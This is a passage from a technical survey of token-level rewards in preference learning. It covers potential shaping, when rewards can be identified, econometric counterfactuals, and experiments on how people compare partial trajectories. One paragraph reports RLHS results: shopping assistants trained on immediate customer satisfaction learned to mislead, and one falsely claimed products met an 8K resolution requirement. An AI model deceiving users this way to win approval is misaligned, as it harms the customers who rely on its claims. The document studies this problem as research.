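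Reinforced token optimization (RTO) uses token scores as rewards in a further round of reinforcement learning. In its theoretical version, Zhong and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, estimate the weights from comparisons, and subtract a penalty where data are scarce. They bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The bound applies to the policy, not to individual token rewards, and it shrinks with more data only if the comparisons cover the features well.

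The theorem does not cover the practical version of RTO, which has no features and instead uses the log-ratios of a DPO model as token rewards, on the ground that their totals reproduce the preferences. This version also adds a separate reward model's score for the finished response. The score matters because the log-ratios contain nothing that the DPO model lacks. If they were the only reward, and beta and the reference model stayed the same, the best policy would be the DPO model itself.

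Process reward models score each step of a solution, and usually need labels for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, instead train a model whose log-ratio for a whole solution predicts whether the solution is correct. They then add up the log-ratios as far as each step. If q(s) is this running total at prefix s, and ρ(y) is the total for a finished response y, they prove that

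q(s) = beta·log(average of exp(ρ(y)/beta)),

where the average is over the reference model's continuations of s. In the toy language, q(b) is 0.19. The two responses that start with b have totals of 0.76 and −1.24, the average of their exponentials is 1.21, and the log of that is again 0.19. Yuan and colleagues also show that q lies between the ordinary average of the totals, here −0.24, and their maximum, 0.76.

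The equation holds for any two language models that give every token a nonzero probability, trained or untrained, because it follows from probabilities summing to one. It proves that the step scores are consistent with the model's own score for the finished solution. How well that score matches the solution's correctness depends on the training.

Yuan and colleagues define the reward of a step as the change in q, and report that other researchers use the step's correctness or the Q-value itself. Log-ratio methods also differ. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) tests step scores using both the total up to the end of a step and the total within the step. The second token of ba would score 0.76 by the running total and 0.57 by the within-step total.

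Yuan and colleagues also use labels on single solutions, and with these the log-ratio form becomes a real restriction. Adding the same constant to the reward of every solution to a prompt doesn't change pairwise comparisons, but with single-solution labels the log-ratio itself has to equal the log odds that the solution is correct. If every solution to an easy problem were correct, every log-ratio would have to be positive, which is impossible. Given unlimited solutions from the reference model, the best fit would set every log-ratio to zero and give each solution a 50% chance of being correct.

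In reward redistribution (RED), Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use an ordinary reward model to score the text after every token and treat the change in score as that token's reward. If adding a token raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6, that token earns 0.5. They argue that this changes a response's total reward only by the score of the bare prompt, and that it is a form of potential shaping, so the best policy stays the same. Both points are correct, but they would also hold if the scores of unfinished responses were random numbers, so they don't show that the individual token rewards are accurate. Li and colleagues say that the redistribution need not be optimal for training to succeed.

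Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, state more explicitly what a score for an unfinished response has to contain. They note that a Bradley-Terry model of whole responses does not describe preferences between partial ones, and they compare two prefixes by the reward so far plus the value of continuing. In the toy language, a scores 1 + 0 and b scores 0 + 1.43. The 0.43 lead for b equals the gap between the two log-ratios.

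Xiao and colleagues cannot compute the value of continuing for real text, so they cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and keep the original preference label. This assumes that the cut does not reverse the ranking. When they generated new endings for the cut responses, a reward model's ranking matched the original in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the models and data. They also find that the gap in expected quality between two prefixes levels off as the prefixes get longer, and infer that the difference in the value of continuing becomes negligible. But the quality gap is the sum of the differences in reward so far and in the value of continuing. Shaping can move any amount from one to the other, so the finding cannot show that either difference is negligible, though their method needs only the sum.

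### A reproducible convention

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) accepts that the token-level reward is not unique under potential shaping. It uses the log-ratio as a canonical choice from the class of equivalent rewards, and does not claim that its method would work equally well with every member of that class. Anyone with the same trained model and reference model will compute the same log-ratios, and the paper reports that they help in training.

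The choice among rewards that imply the same preferences can affect the speed of learning a good deal. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a learner must find the response to which a strong model assigns the highest probability. Each response is three tokens long, and there are two possible tokens at each step. If the learner is given only the log-probability of each whole response, it may have to try all eight. If it is given the log-probability of each token, and the best response has a probability of at least 1/2, four tries are enough, because a prefix with a probability below 1/2 cannot lead to the best response. Assigning the whole log-probability to the last token would give an equivalent reward, but the learner could no longer use it to rule out prefixes.

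Se-DPO goes further by making the convention part of the loss, so a choice that made no difference to the preferences now affects what the model learns. It multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight that depends on the size of the log-ratio and on how uncertain the reference model is at that point. The weights average 1 in each response. With equal weights, every member of the class puts ba ahead of aa by 1. Suppose instead that the token whose score is further from zero in each response gets a weight of 1.5 and the other token 0.5. The lead is then 1.31 under the log-ratio rewards, 1.5 under the true rewards, and 7.5 under the shaped rewards that give 7 and −6 to the two tokens of ba and 0 to both tokens of aa.

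Zhao and colleagues derive their weights by assuming that each log-ratio is a true token reward plus random noise. If "true reward" means the annotators' reward, the assumption fails, because the difference V(sv) − V(s) is not random and does not shrink with more data. The assumption is more reasonable if "true reward" means the log-ratio that training will eventually reach. Early log-ratios are still some distance from those eventual values, since only 56% of the tokens with the largest log-ratios early in training were still among the largest late in training.

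They also obtain the weights by letting beta vary between positions. They solve for each position separately, which leaves a term that differs between two responses once they diverge, and they describe the resulting loss as an approximation. A derivation that accounted for later positions would remove this term. If each prefix s had its own fixed beta_s, the sum of beta_s·log(π(v | s) / π_ref(v | s)) along a response would again equal G − V(prompt). But that sum multiplies each log-ratio by beta_s, while Se-DPO's weights are proportional to 1/beta_s, so the case for the weights rests on how well the trained models perform.

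A more modest interpretation of the scores avoids these difficulties. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which also splits the DPO reward into token log-ratios, describes each one as the local deviation of the trained model from the reference model. This description is true by definition and requires no assumption about annotators. A score of −0.24 for opening with *a* means that training made this opening about 21% less likely, whatever the annotators thought of the token.

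## Which uses are safe without identified rewards

A developer who trains a model on token scores may not mind if the scores differ from what annotators valued, as long as every reward that fits the data would lead to the same model. Econometricians distinguish between recovering a reward, which means determining its value for every action in every state, and predicting behaviour under a change, which they call a counterfactual. Predicting a counterfactual is less demanding, because it is identified if all the rewards that fit the data give the same prediction, even when the data cannot single out one of them.

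Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, illustrate the difference with American farmland. Field owners decide whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier study set some of the switching costs to zero to identify the model. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead used land resale prices to help estimate those costs, and rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response of planting to crop returns. But they predict different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertilizer tax, and in some cases the responses go in opposite directions.

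### Testing a counterfactual

Let r_J be the list of rewards for some reference action J, one for each state. Choice data then determine the rewards of any other action a through

r_a = A_a·r_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − gamma·F_a)(I − gamma·F_J)⁻¹.

F_a is the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, I is the identity matrix, and the analyst can calculate b_a from the transitions and the observed choices. The analyst cannot recover r_J from the choices, so a prediction is identified only if it is the same for every possible r_J. Kalouptsidi and colleagues turn this into a condition on the transitions and the proposed change. For example, if only the transitions or the discount factor change, the new A_a must equal the old one for every action, which is very restrictive.

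Some changes are provably safe without identified rewards, whatever the transitions are. An analyst can add amounts fixed in advance to the rewards, multiply all rewards by the same number, or remove an action without altering the transitions of the others. Multiplying the rewards of only some actions is not safe. In Rust's bus problem, an analyst can safely raise the cost of a new engine by a fixed amount, such as one unit on the scale of the noise. Raising it by 10% is safe only if Rust's assumptions about costs are right, because the size of the increase depends on the original cost, which is unknown without them.

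On a token tree, two rewards that fit the same data differ by Φ(sv) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. Adding the same bonus to both rewards doesn't change that difference, and doubling both doubles the potential. Banning a token removes some branches but doesn't change the difference on the rest. In each case the two rewards still differ only by shaping, so the writer behaves the same under both.

The table shows how often a forward-looking writer opens with "a" after each of several changes to the toy language, under three sets of rewards that fit the same data. The log-ratio rewards come from the fair-coin reference model with a beta of 1.

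| Change | True rewards | Log-ratio rewards | Everything paid at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Ban a after b | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Add 1 to the reward for opening with a | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Double the reward for opening with a | 64% | 34% | 39% |
| Lower gamma from 1 to 0.5 | 57% | 39% | 45% |
| End every response after one token | 73% | 39% | 50% |

The real writer's reward for opening with *a* is 1, so adding 1 to it has the same effect as doubling it. But predicting the effect of doubling requires knowing the reward. The log-ratio for the same token is −0.24, so doubling that instead makes the opening look worse when it should look better.

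Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, with the transitions and discount factor unchanged, switching to an equivalent reward shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies is identified. The effect of removing options from someone who then adapts to the smaller menu is one such difference. When the editor bans a after b, the writer's average return falls by 0.62, whichever equivalent reward we use.

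Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show that a change's effect on behaviour can be predictable even when its effect on welfare is unknown. In the toy language, doubling every reward produces the same new behaviour under all three sets of rewards. But the average return rises by 2.06 under the true rewards and by 0.82 under the log-ratios, because the unknown constant in the returns doubles too.

### Training, ranking and search

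Training a model on the same token tree is safe for similar reasons. An equivalent reward adds the same constant to the return of every response to a prompt, and this constant cancels in the formula for the best model under a KL penalty. A developer can therefore train on any equivalent reward, even with a new beta or reference model, banned words, or a fixed penalty per token. Training may be faster with some equivalent rewards, but it produces the same model if it reaches the optimum.

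Ranking finished responses to one prompt is also safe, since a shared constant cannot reorder them. If one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, each with its own unknown constant for the prompt, the sum of their returns still ranks the responses correctly, because the two constants add up to one that all the responses share. At the token level, the two potentials add up to another potential.

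Other ways of combining returns can fail. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and another scores 1 for both. The first has the higher sum, but a developer who judges each response by its lower score would pick the second. Adding 5 to every safety return, which no comparison could detect, doesn't change the order by sum, but the developer would now pick the first. Such a shift can also change which responses are rejected by a rule that excludes any safety return below zero.

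Search during generation is safe if the rewards and the value function match. Some decoders look several tokens ahead and choose the continuation with the highest total of rewards, reference log-probabilities and the soft value of the prefix where the search stops. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues substitute the formula for the log-ratio into this total. The intermediate values cancel, and the value at the end of the search cancels with the one the decoder added, which leaves

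V(prompt) + beta·Σ log π*(v | s).

V(prompt) is the same for every continuation, so the search looks for the continuation that is most likely under the optimal model. With the true toy rewards and a search of one token, a scores 1 − 0.69 + 0 = 0.31 and b scores 0 − 0.69 + 1.43 = 0.74. Each score is the optimal model's log-probability (−0.93 for a and −0.50 for b) plus V(prompt), which is 1.24.

This result does not hold if the value function doesn't match the rewards. If the whole reward is assigned to the last token, the prefix a has a value of 1. Combining that value with the true rewards counts the reward for a twice, which raises the score of a to 1.31 and makes the decoder pick the wrong opening.

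Rafailov and colleagues tested likelihood search on a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarizes Reddit posts. They used beam search, which keeps several likely partial responses at each step. Five beams raised the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. They interpret this as over-optimization of the learned reward. Equivalent rewards share any errors in the learned returns, so choosing a different equivalent reward would not have prevented the decline.

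### Cutting responses short

The last row of the table shows a failure that involves no unusual change to the rewards. Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons of two-token responses and then deploys the model on a display with room for only one token. The three rewards agree on every two-token response but differ on single tokens. The true reward favours a by 1 to 0, the log-ratio reward favours b by 0.19 to −0.24, and the reward given only at the last token is zero for both.

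They disagree here because shaping cancels only if all finished responses have the same potential. Cutting the responses turns the prefixes a and b into finished responses, and their potentials differ. For the log-ratio rewards, the potentials are the soft values, 0 for a and 1.43 for b, so b gets credit for a continuation that will never appear. In econometric terms, the developer has changed the transitions, since each prefix now leads to the end instead of to a second choice.

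If an editor instead required the second token always to be b, the writer would again have only one real decision, between the complete responses ab and bb. The difference in return between these is known, and all three rewards would favour a as the first token. To choose between one-token responses, the developer needs comparisons of one-token responses.

A discount factor below 1 acts as a partial cut, so the log-ratios and the true rewards can favor different responses. If a developer trains on undiscounted token rewards with a gamma of 0.4, the best response under the true rewards opens with `a`, since `aa` is worth 1 and `ba` only 0.8, but the best response under the log-ratios is still `ba`. Adding up the scores of selected tokens, or moving a highly scored phrase into another response, has the same problem, because the potentials at the ends of the selected pieces no longer cancel.

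### Tool outputs and users' replies

Everything so far assumes that the chosen token determines the next prefix. An agent that searches the web or talks to a customer cannot know what text will come back. There are then two ways to write potential shaping. One uses the potential of the state that the agent actually reaches:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The other averages over the states it might reach:

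r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

They are identical on a token tree, but the search query example shows how they can differ elsewhere. The query is equally likely to lead to a useful page, for a return of 2, or a useless one, for a return of 0. Suppose the agent can also answer from memory, for a return of 1. The reference model picks either option equally often, and beta is 1. Both options have the same average return, so the optimal model also picks them equally often, and every log-ratio is zero. The table uses the soft values as potentials, which makes the averaged version equal to the log-ratio.

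| Transcript | Return | Total with shaping for each transition | Total with averaged shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Query, useful page | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Query, useless page | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Shaping each transition lowers every transcript's total by 1, so comparisons of finished transcripts don't change. Averaged shaping erases the differences between the transcripts. Ranking finished responses by their log-ratios is therefore unsafe for this agent, although it is safe for ordinary text.

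Both versions lead to the same best policy as long as the search engine stays the same. If a new engine always returned the useful page, querying would become better than memory by 1. The rewards shaped for each transition reflect this because they depend on the page that arrives. Under the averaged version, querying and memory would still be equal, because it has the old engine's success rate built in. Choices determine the reward only up to averaged shaping, so we cannot use the agent's choices with the old engine to work out how it should use the new one. We can use comparisons of transcripts, because they determine each transcript's return up to a shared constant, and a new engine that returns the same pages only changes how often each transcript occurs.

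In agents of this kind, the log-ratios no longer add up to the return, but Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that the log-ratio between an optimal model and its reference still equals the optimal advantage of each token. They call this the progress advantage. In the search example, the query scores 0, which is correct as a judgement of the decision, since querying was neither better nor worse than answering from memory.

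A score for decisions is an imperfect guide for picking the best of several finished attempts, because some succeed by luck. Oh and colleagues ran a controlled test in which they knew the true reference model. They sampled 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles and selected one attempt per puzzle by its average progress advantage. In Sokoban, where moves always work as intended, the selected attempt succeeded on every puzzle. In FrozenLake, where the intended move happens only 80% of the time, selection beat a random pick but stayed far below the best possible result. Oh and colleagues attribute this gap to the random transitions.

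The score was still useful on more realistic tasks. Across four agent benchmarks, using it to choose among eight attempts, instead of picking one at random, raised the average success rate from 33.1% to 38.8% for one model and from 54.7% to 62.1% for another. Oh and colleagues used public base models as stand-ins for the true reference models in these tests. They also assumed that post-training had brought the models close to the optimum, which they concede is hard to check.

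### Whether training needs step labels

The identification problem is largely irrelevant to training when the token tree is fixed, as many developers would expect. The goal of training is a model that produces responses with high returns, and comparisons identify those returns up to a constant. Rawat and Rust say the two fields have different priorities because researchers in inverse reinforcement learning mainly want to train agents, while econometricians want to evaluate policies that nobody has tried. It is less clear that training works as well with a finite number of outcome labels as with labels for every step.

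Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that it can, under certain conditions. Their learner has n recorded trajectories of H steps, each with only a total reward. It picks the step rewards whose sums best match the totals, then uses them to evaluate other policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's value is at most a constant times

H^(3/2)·√(C·log(|R|/δ) / n).

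Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often that action appears in that state in the recorded data. Learning from step labels also requires this kind of coverage, so the bound for outcome labels is worse by at most some factors of H.

Step rewards can be badly wrong individually and still give an accurate total for a new policy that combines familiar beginnings and endings in new ways. The proof relies on states that many trajectories share. If many different beginnings lead to a state and many different endings follow it, the errors can cancel in every combination only if all the beginnings have nearly the same error and all the endings have nearly the opposite one. This shared error acts as a potential that depends only on the state,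 so the errors also nearly cancel in new combinations.

On a token tree, only one path leads to each prefix, so there are no alternative paths to recombine. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage must therefore hold for whole responses. If each of 400 tokens is 10% more likely under the new model than under the old one, the whole response is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times as likely. The theorem extends to Bradley-Terry comparisons and to DPO, but for ordinary text its guarantee is useful only for models that stay close to the one that produced the data. It is better suited to robots and other agents that can reach the same state by different routes.

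Jia and colleagues also examine two common substitutes for step labels, the advantage and the Q-function. They prove that the advantage under any policy works as a step reward, because its total differs from the true return by a constant on average. The Q-function can fail, because it counts later rewards again at every earlier step. If one response earns 0 and then 1, and another earns 1.5 and then 0, the Q-values add up to 2 for the first and 1.5 for the second. A learner that maximizes their sum therefore picks the first response, which has the lower total reward.

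These results concern data already collected. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses what to try next. They prove that it can find a nearly optimal policy from total rewards or comparisons if its candidate functions can represent the true rewards and values, and if a single data distribution could cover every policy it might consider. The guarantee requires a further technical condition only if transitions are random. On a full token tree with unrestricted policies, the measure of this coverage equals the number of possible responses, so a useful guarantee requires a much narrower set of policies.

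In Chen and colleagues' method, the learner estimates rewards and values together. They show that fitting a reward model first and then using it to explore can leave the learner stuck, gathering no useful data however long it runs. They also construct a problem with only two steps and known transitions, in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. The number of attempts the learner needs grows roughly as d² with step labels, but exponentially in d with outcome labels alone.

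## Experiments on how people compare sequences

The proofs so far assume that a judge compares the total rewards of two responses. Only experiments can show whether people do this, and most of the relevant ones use short clips of a simulated vehicle instead of text. These experiments suggest that people who see part of a sequence also consider how it is likely to continue.

### Three models of a comparison

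A segment is a run of consecutive steps, which for text means the tokens between one prefix, s₀, and a later one, s_n. Three models give each segment a score, and in all three the log odds of preferring one segment to another equal the difference in their scores. If the rewards along the segment are r₀ to r_{n−1}, the scores are

partial return = r₀ + … + r_{n−1}

negative regret = r₀ + … + r_{n−1} + V\*(s_n) − V\*(s₀)

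bootstrapped return = r₀ + … + r_{n−1} + V̂(s_n).

V\*(s) is the highest expected return achievable from s, with an ordinary maximum rather than the soft value. V̂(s) is the return that the person making the comparison expects from s, whether or not that expectation is correct. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* introduced the regret model, and *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposed the bootstrapped model.

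Suppose a van receives a reward of −1 for every move until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it driving two squares towards the destination, and another shows it driving two squares away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the van wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them.

In the toy language, the models disagree about which opening is better when the judge sees only the first token.

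| How the judge compares | Score of a | Score of b | Share preferring a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Negative regret | −1 | 0 | 27% |
| Bootstrapped return, expecting the best continuation | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Bootstrapped return, expecting a fair coin | 1 | 1 | 50% |

### Finished responses

The disagreement disappears when both responses are finished and answer the same prompt. Let their returns be G₁ and G₂. Nothing follows the last token, so V\*(s_n) and V̂(s_n) are both zero. The differences in score are then

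partial return: G₁ − G₂

negative regret: (G₁ − V\*(s₀)) − (G₂ − V\*(s₀)) = G₁ − G₂

bootstrapped return: (G₁ + 0) − (G₂ + 0) = G₁ − G₂.

The earlier results about finished responses therefore hold under any of the three models. The choice of model matters for unfinished responses, single turns of a longer conversation, and segments that start from different prompts.

It also matters when an agent's environment is random. Good luck then lowers the regret given by the formula above, so the regret model adds up V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps instead, where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. In the earlier example of an agent that can search or answer from memory, both decisions are equally good on average, so every transcript has zero regret, and a judge who follows this model is indifferent between a lucky search and an unlucky one. The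 lucky search has a return that is higher by 2, so a judge who follows partial return prefers it 88% of the time.

### The delivery experiment

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested which model describes people better, using 143 participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Coins earned $1, roadblocks cost $1, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate what each model predicted for every pair.

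They excluded 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 comparisons of 1,245 different pairs.

| Model | Average loss on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Start value, partial return and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 |

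The regret model predicted the choices better than partial return did, but neither came close to predicting them all. A loss of 0.573 is roughly equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 56%. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the models' performance gap would probably be smaller on randomly chosen clips.

The fitted weights are more informative than the ranking. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the weight on the end value was 0.94 and the weight on the start value was −0.53. Participants counted what could still follow a clip almost as much as what happened in it. The start value's weight is about halfway between −1, its weight under regret, and 0, its weight under bootstrapped return with correct expectations. The evidence against partial return is much stronger than the evidence for either alternative.

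The choice of model also affected how well the learned rewards guided driving. Rewards learned with the partial-return model from the first 1,437 comparisons led to worse driving than random moves, while those learned with the regret model led to nearly optimal driving. The researchers then collected extra pairs designed to help the partial-return model. With all the data, both models led to nearly optimal driving, though the regret model succeeded more often with small samples.

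### What each model can identify

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also gives cases in which even unlimited partial-return comparisons don't reveal the best behaviour. In one, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss is worth −10. A judge who never errs ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whether a win is worth 9 or 11, but gambling is the better choice only when a win is worth 11.

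Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, so noise in the verdicts does not help identify the constant. But the constant can change the best policy when episodes can end at different times. If each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, adding 2 makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. The discount factor causes a similar problem when every segment is a single step, because it then has no effect on partial return.

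Regret comparisons avoid these problems. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are best. The paper proves that these comparisons identify the set of optimal policies, with or without noise.

Partial return fitted the van data worst, but it would be more useful for recovering per-token rewards. Negative regret is a sum of advantages under the optimal policy, which potential shaping doesn't change, so preferences based on regret can't determine the potential. If people compared single tokens by partial return, their preferences would identify the differences between the tokens' rewards.

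### Fitting the wrong model

Most reward-learning software assumes partial return. In a follow-up, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what such software learns if people actually judge by regret. The software looks for any function of single steps whose sums explain the verdicts, so with enough data it finds the advantage under the optimal policy. (The log-ratio reward in DPO is an advantage too, but because of the training objective, however people judge fragments.)

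In the toy language, a developer who mistook this advantage for the reward would conclude that a is the worse opening token. But the mistake need not harm the trained policy. The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, so the highest possible total from any state is also zero. An agent that always picks the action with the highest advantage is therefore optimal, whatever discount factor the developer chooses. Using the advantage as the reward is potential shaping with V\* as the potential.

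A learned advantage function contains errors, and its maximum in each state may not be zero. Knox and colleagues studied the consequences in 90 small grid worlds, using simulated judges who followed the regret model. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two steps) and whether the judges made errors, giving 1,080 runs. In each run they compared an agent that used the learned function as a reward with one that picked the action the function scored highest.

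The two agents performed equally well in all but 75 runs. Knox and colleagues hypothesized that the difference in these runs depended on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If some loop has a positive total score, an agent that treats the scores as rewards can repeat it forever and never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when it shouldn't. The hypothesis correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

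As a partial remedy, they also tested adding steps after the end of an episode to the training segments, with the reward for those steps fixed at zero. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to zero. In a separate test, agents learned faster from the estimated advantage than from the true reward, because the advantage already accounts for later consequences.

A token tree has no loops because no prefix recurs, but a constant error per token still biases scores by length. An error of 0.01 per token adds 1 to the relative score of a response that is 100 tokens longer. Comparing finished responses of different lengths would expose this error, but comparing fragments of equal length would not.

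Knox and colleagues apply their argument to chatbots by treating each complete reply as one action in a conversation. Developers usually train a chatbot to give the reply with the highest learned score, ignoring later turns. If annotators judge only the immediate merit of a reply, this method neglects the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. If they judge by regret, the score already includes that effect, and the highest-scoring reply is the right one. The training code is the same in both cases, so its success does not show which description of the annotators is correct.

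### Goals and beliefs

The regret model assumes that people know the best possible continuation. Marklund and Van Roy object that developers often want AI systems for tasks where people do not know the best continuation. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving by the left edge reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. An analyst who knows the true layout and uses the regret model would conclude that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

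In the bootstrapped model, the preference instead comes from a high V̂ at the left edge, and the reward there stays low. V̂ can be separated from the reward because it depends only on where a segment ends. If two segments take different routes to the same state, V̂ cancels and the comparison depends only on the rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two axioms, if a reward function and a value function together reproduce all of a person's preferences between segments, the reward function correctly ranks the person's long-run prospects. The first axiom is that some reward function of states and actions expresses the person's long-run preferences. The second is that the person compares segments by imagining how each would continue, using the same beliefs for every comparison about how the agent acts and the world responds. These beliefs can be false, but they must imply that the starting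 point doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

A simulation illustrates the theorem with two people who both want a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believes the robot can pass through walls. Their choices differ, but the fitted model recovered the same reward from both. The model needed about 15,000 comparisons of short segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both segments ended in the same state.

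The model also works if people judge by partial return, which is the special case where V̂ is zero everywhere. It fails if they judge by regret calculated from false beliefs, because those beliefs are then part of every step's score.

Reward is much harder to separate from V̂ in text. Two different responses to one prompt never reach the same prefix, so V̂ cancels only when both are finished. Before then, comparisons reveal only differences in the sum of the reward so far and V̂. In the toy language, they can't distinguish a judge who gives the opening b a reward of 0 and expects 2 to follow from one who gives it a reward of 2 and expects nothing more. The theorem avoids this problem because it also uses segments with different starting points. For text, that would mean showing a judge ba twice, once counting both tokens and once counting only the last, and asking which was better.

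Attributing the 2 to the wrong source can matter if the setting changes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example in which mixing even a little of people's instrumental goals into their terminal ones produces a reward function that gives very poor results when optimized.

### Changing how people judge

People may not have one fixed way of comparing segments. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) repeated the delivery task and tried several ways to steer participants. Showing people the partial return or the regret of each clip moved their choices towards the corresponding model, in groups of about 40. Training people to calculate one of these quantities also moved their choices towards the corresponding model, in groups of ten.

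Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved choices significantly towards partial return. Asking which reflected better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but with nine people per group the change was not statistically significant.

When participants trained on one task and then judged clips from another, training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. They also note that untrained participants already followed regret more closely than the trained ones followed partial return. In the original task, people trained in partial return followed it more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed poorly, which the researchers attribute to the model's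 identification problems.

The instructions could matter just as much when people compare unfinished text. The annotators who picked the more promising of two truncated summaries were predicting how the summaries would turn out, so their choices should not be read as comparisons of partial returns.

### Annotators of text

Recent studies of people reading text test two assumptions behind the proof that the three models agree, though they do not fit the models to people's choices. One assumption is that annotators judge the whole response. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred except where the reader held the mouse, so the researchers could record which words each person read. Annotators were more likely to skip the later parts of responses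 than the earlier parts. In 54% of trials, they reread something, most often in the response they eventually chose.

Revealing text with a mouse takes more work than ordinary reading, which may have increased the skipping. But a reader who stops early judges only part of the response and has to guess at the rest or ignore it. Suppose half the judges in the toy language read only the first token and expect a fair coin to pick the second. They split evenly between ba and aa, while the others prefer ba 73% of the time. Overall, 62% prefer ba, and a Bradley-Terry fit to this pair estimates the difference in returns as 0.47 instead of 1.

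The other assumption is that nothing of value follows the last token. This is doubtful for advice, whose value depends on what the reader does with it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that annotators judge such text by the outcome they predict, and that the text can distort their prediction. They trained shopping assistants on the judgments of a language model playing the customer. When the simulated customer gave its judgment right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. One trained assistant falsely claimed that two products met the customer's requirement for 8K resolution. When the customer first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, both satisfaction and real value rose. In an online study, human users were also more satisfied and had better outcomes with assistants trained the second way.

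In the bootstrapped model, V̂ is not zero at the end of such a response, and a misleading response can raise it. Comparisons of finished answers then reveal only the sum G + V̂, so collecting more of them would not separate what the reader got (G) from what the reader was led to expect (V̂).

The three models should differ most in conversations of several turns, but common datasets offer little evidence about such conversations. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public dataset, annotators gave preferences only for the assistant's last turn. A more direct test would show people two unfinished answers and vary what they are told about who will complete them. If people judge by partial return or regret, replacing an expert with a careless writer should not affect their choices. If they judge by bootstrapped return, the replacement should make them less willing to choose an opening whose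 value depends on a good continuation.

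## Tests of token-level rewards in language models

Many per-token rewards fit the same preferences, but a trained network gives each token a single score. The network's architecture, pretraining and data influence that score, and they might favour sensible allocations, such as low scores for the words that contain a mistake. Some studies test this by using the scores to locate errors within a response. Others check how well the total scores rank responses, or whether training on the scores improves a model.

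### Altered facts in a summary

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues also examined the token scores of a Reddit summarizer they had trained with DPO from Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. One summary described a job applicant with an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. They changed the offer to 250k and the position to management, then coloured each token by its log-ratio reward. Both errors stood out, while the scores of the other words changed little.

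They called this a qualitative check and asked for larger studies. The theory also predicts this result however annotators' rewards are divided among the tokens. "38" and "250" follow the same prefix, so the difference between their log-ratios is a difference in advantage, which comparisons of whole responses identify. Even if the annotators' penalty fell entirely on the last token, "250" would still get a low score, because it makes a bad summary almost certain. The colours therefore cannot show which tokens carry the reward. They may also partly reflect how surprising the figure is, since few readers would expect such an offer. Substituting an equally surprising but correct figure would test this.

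### Prefix values and error location

ProcessBench, a larger test, contains worked solutions to mathematics problems, and a model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on flawed and correct solutions.

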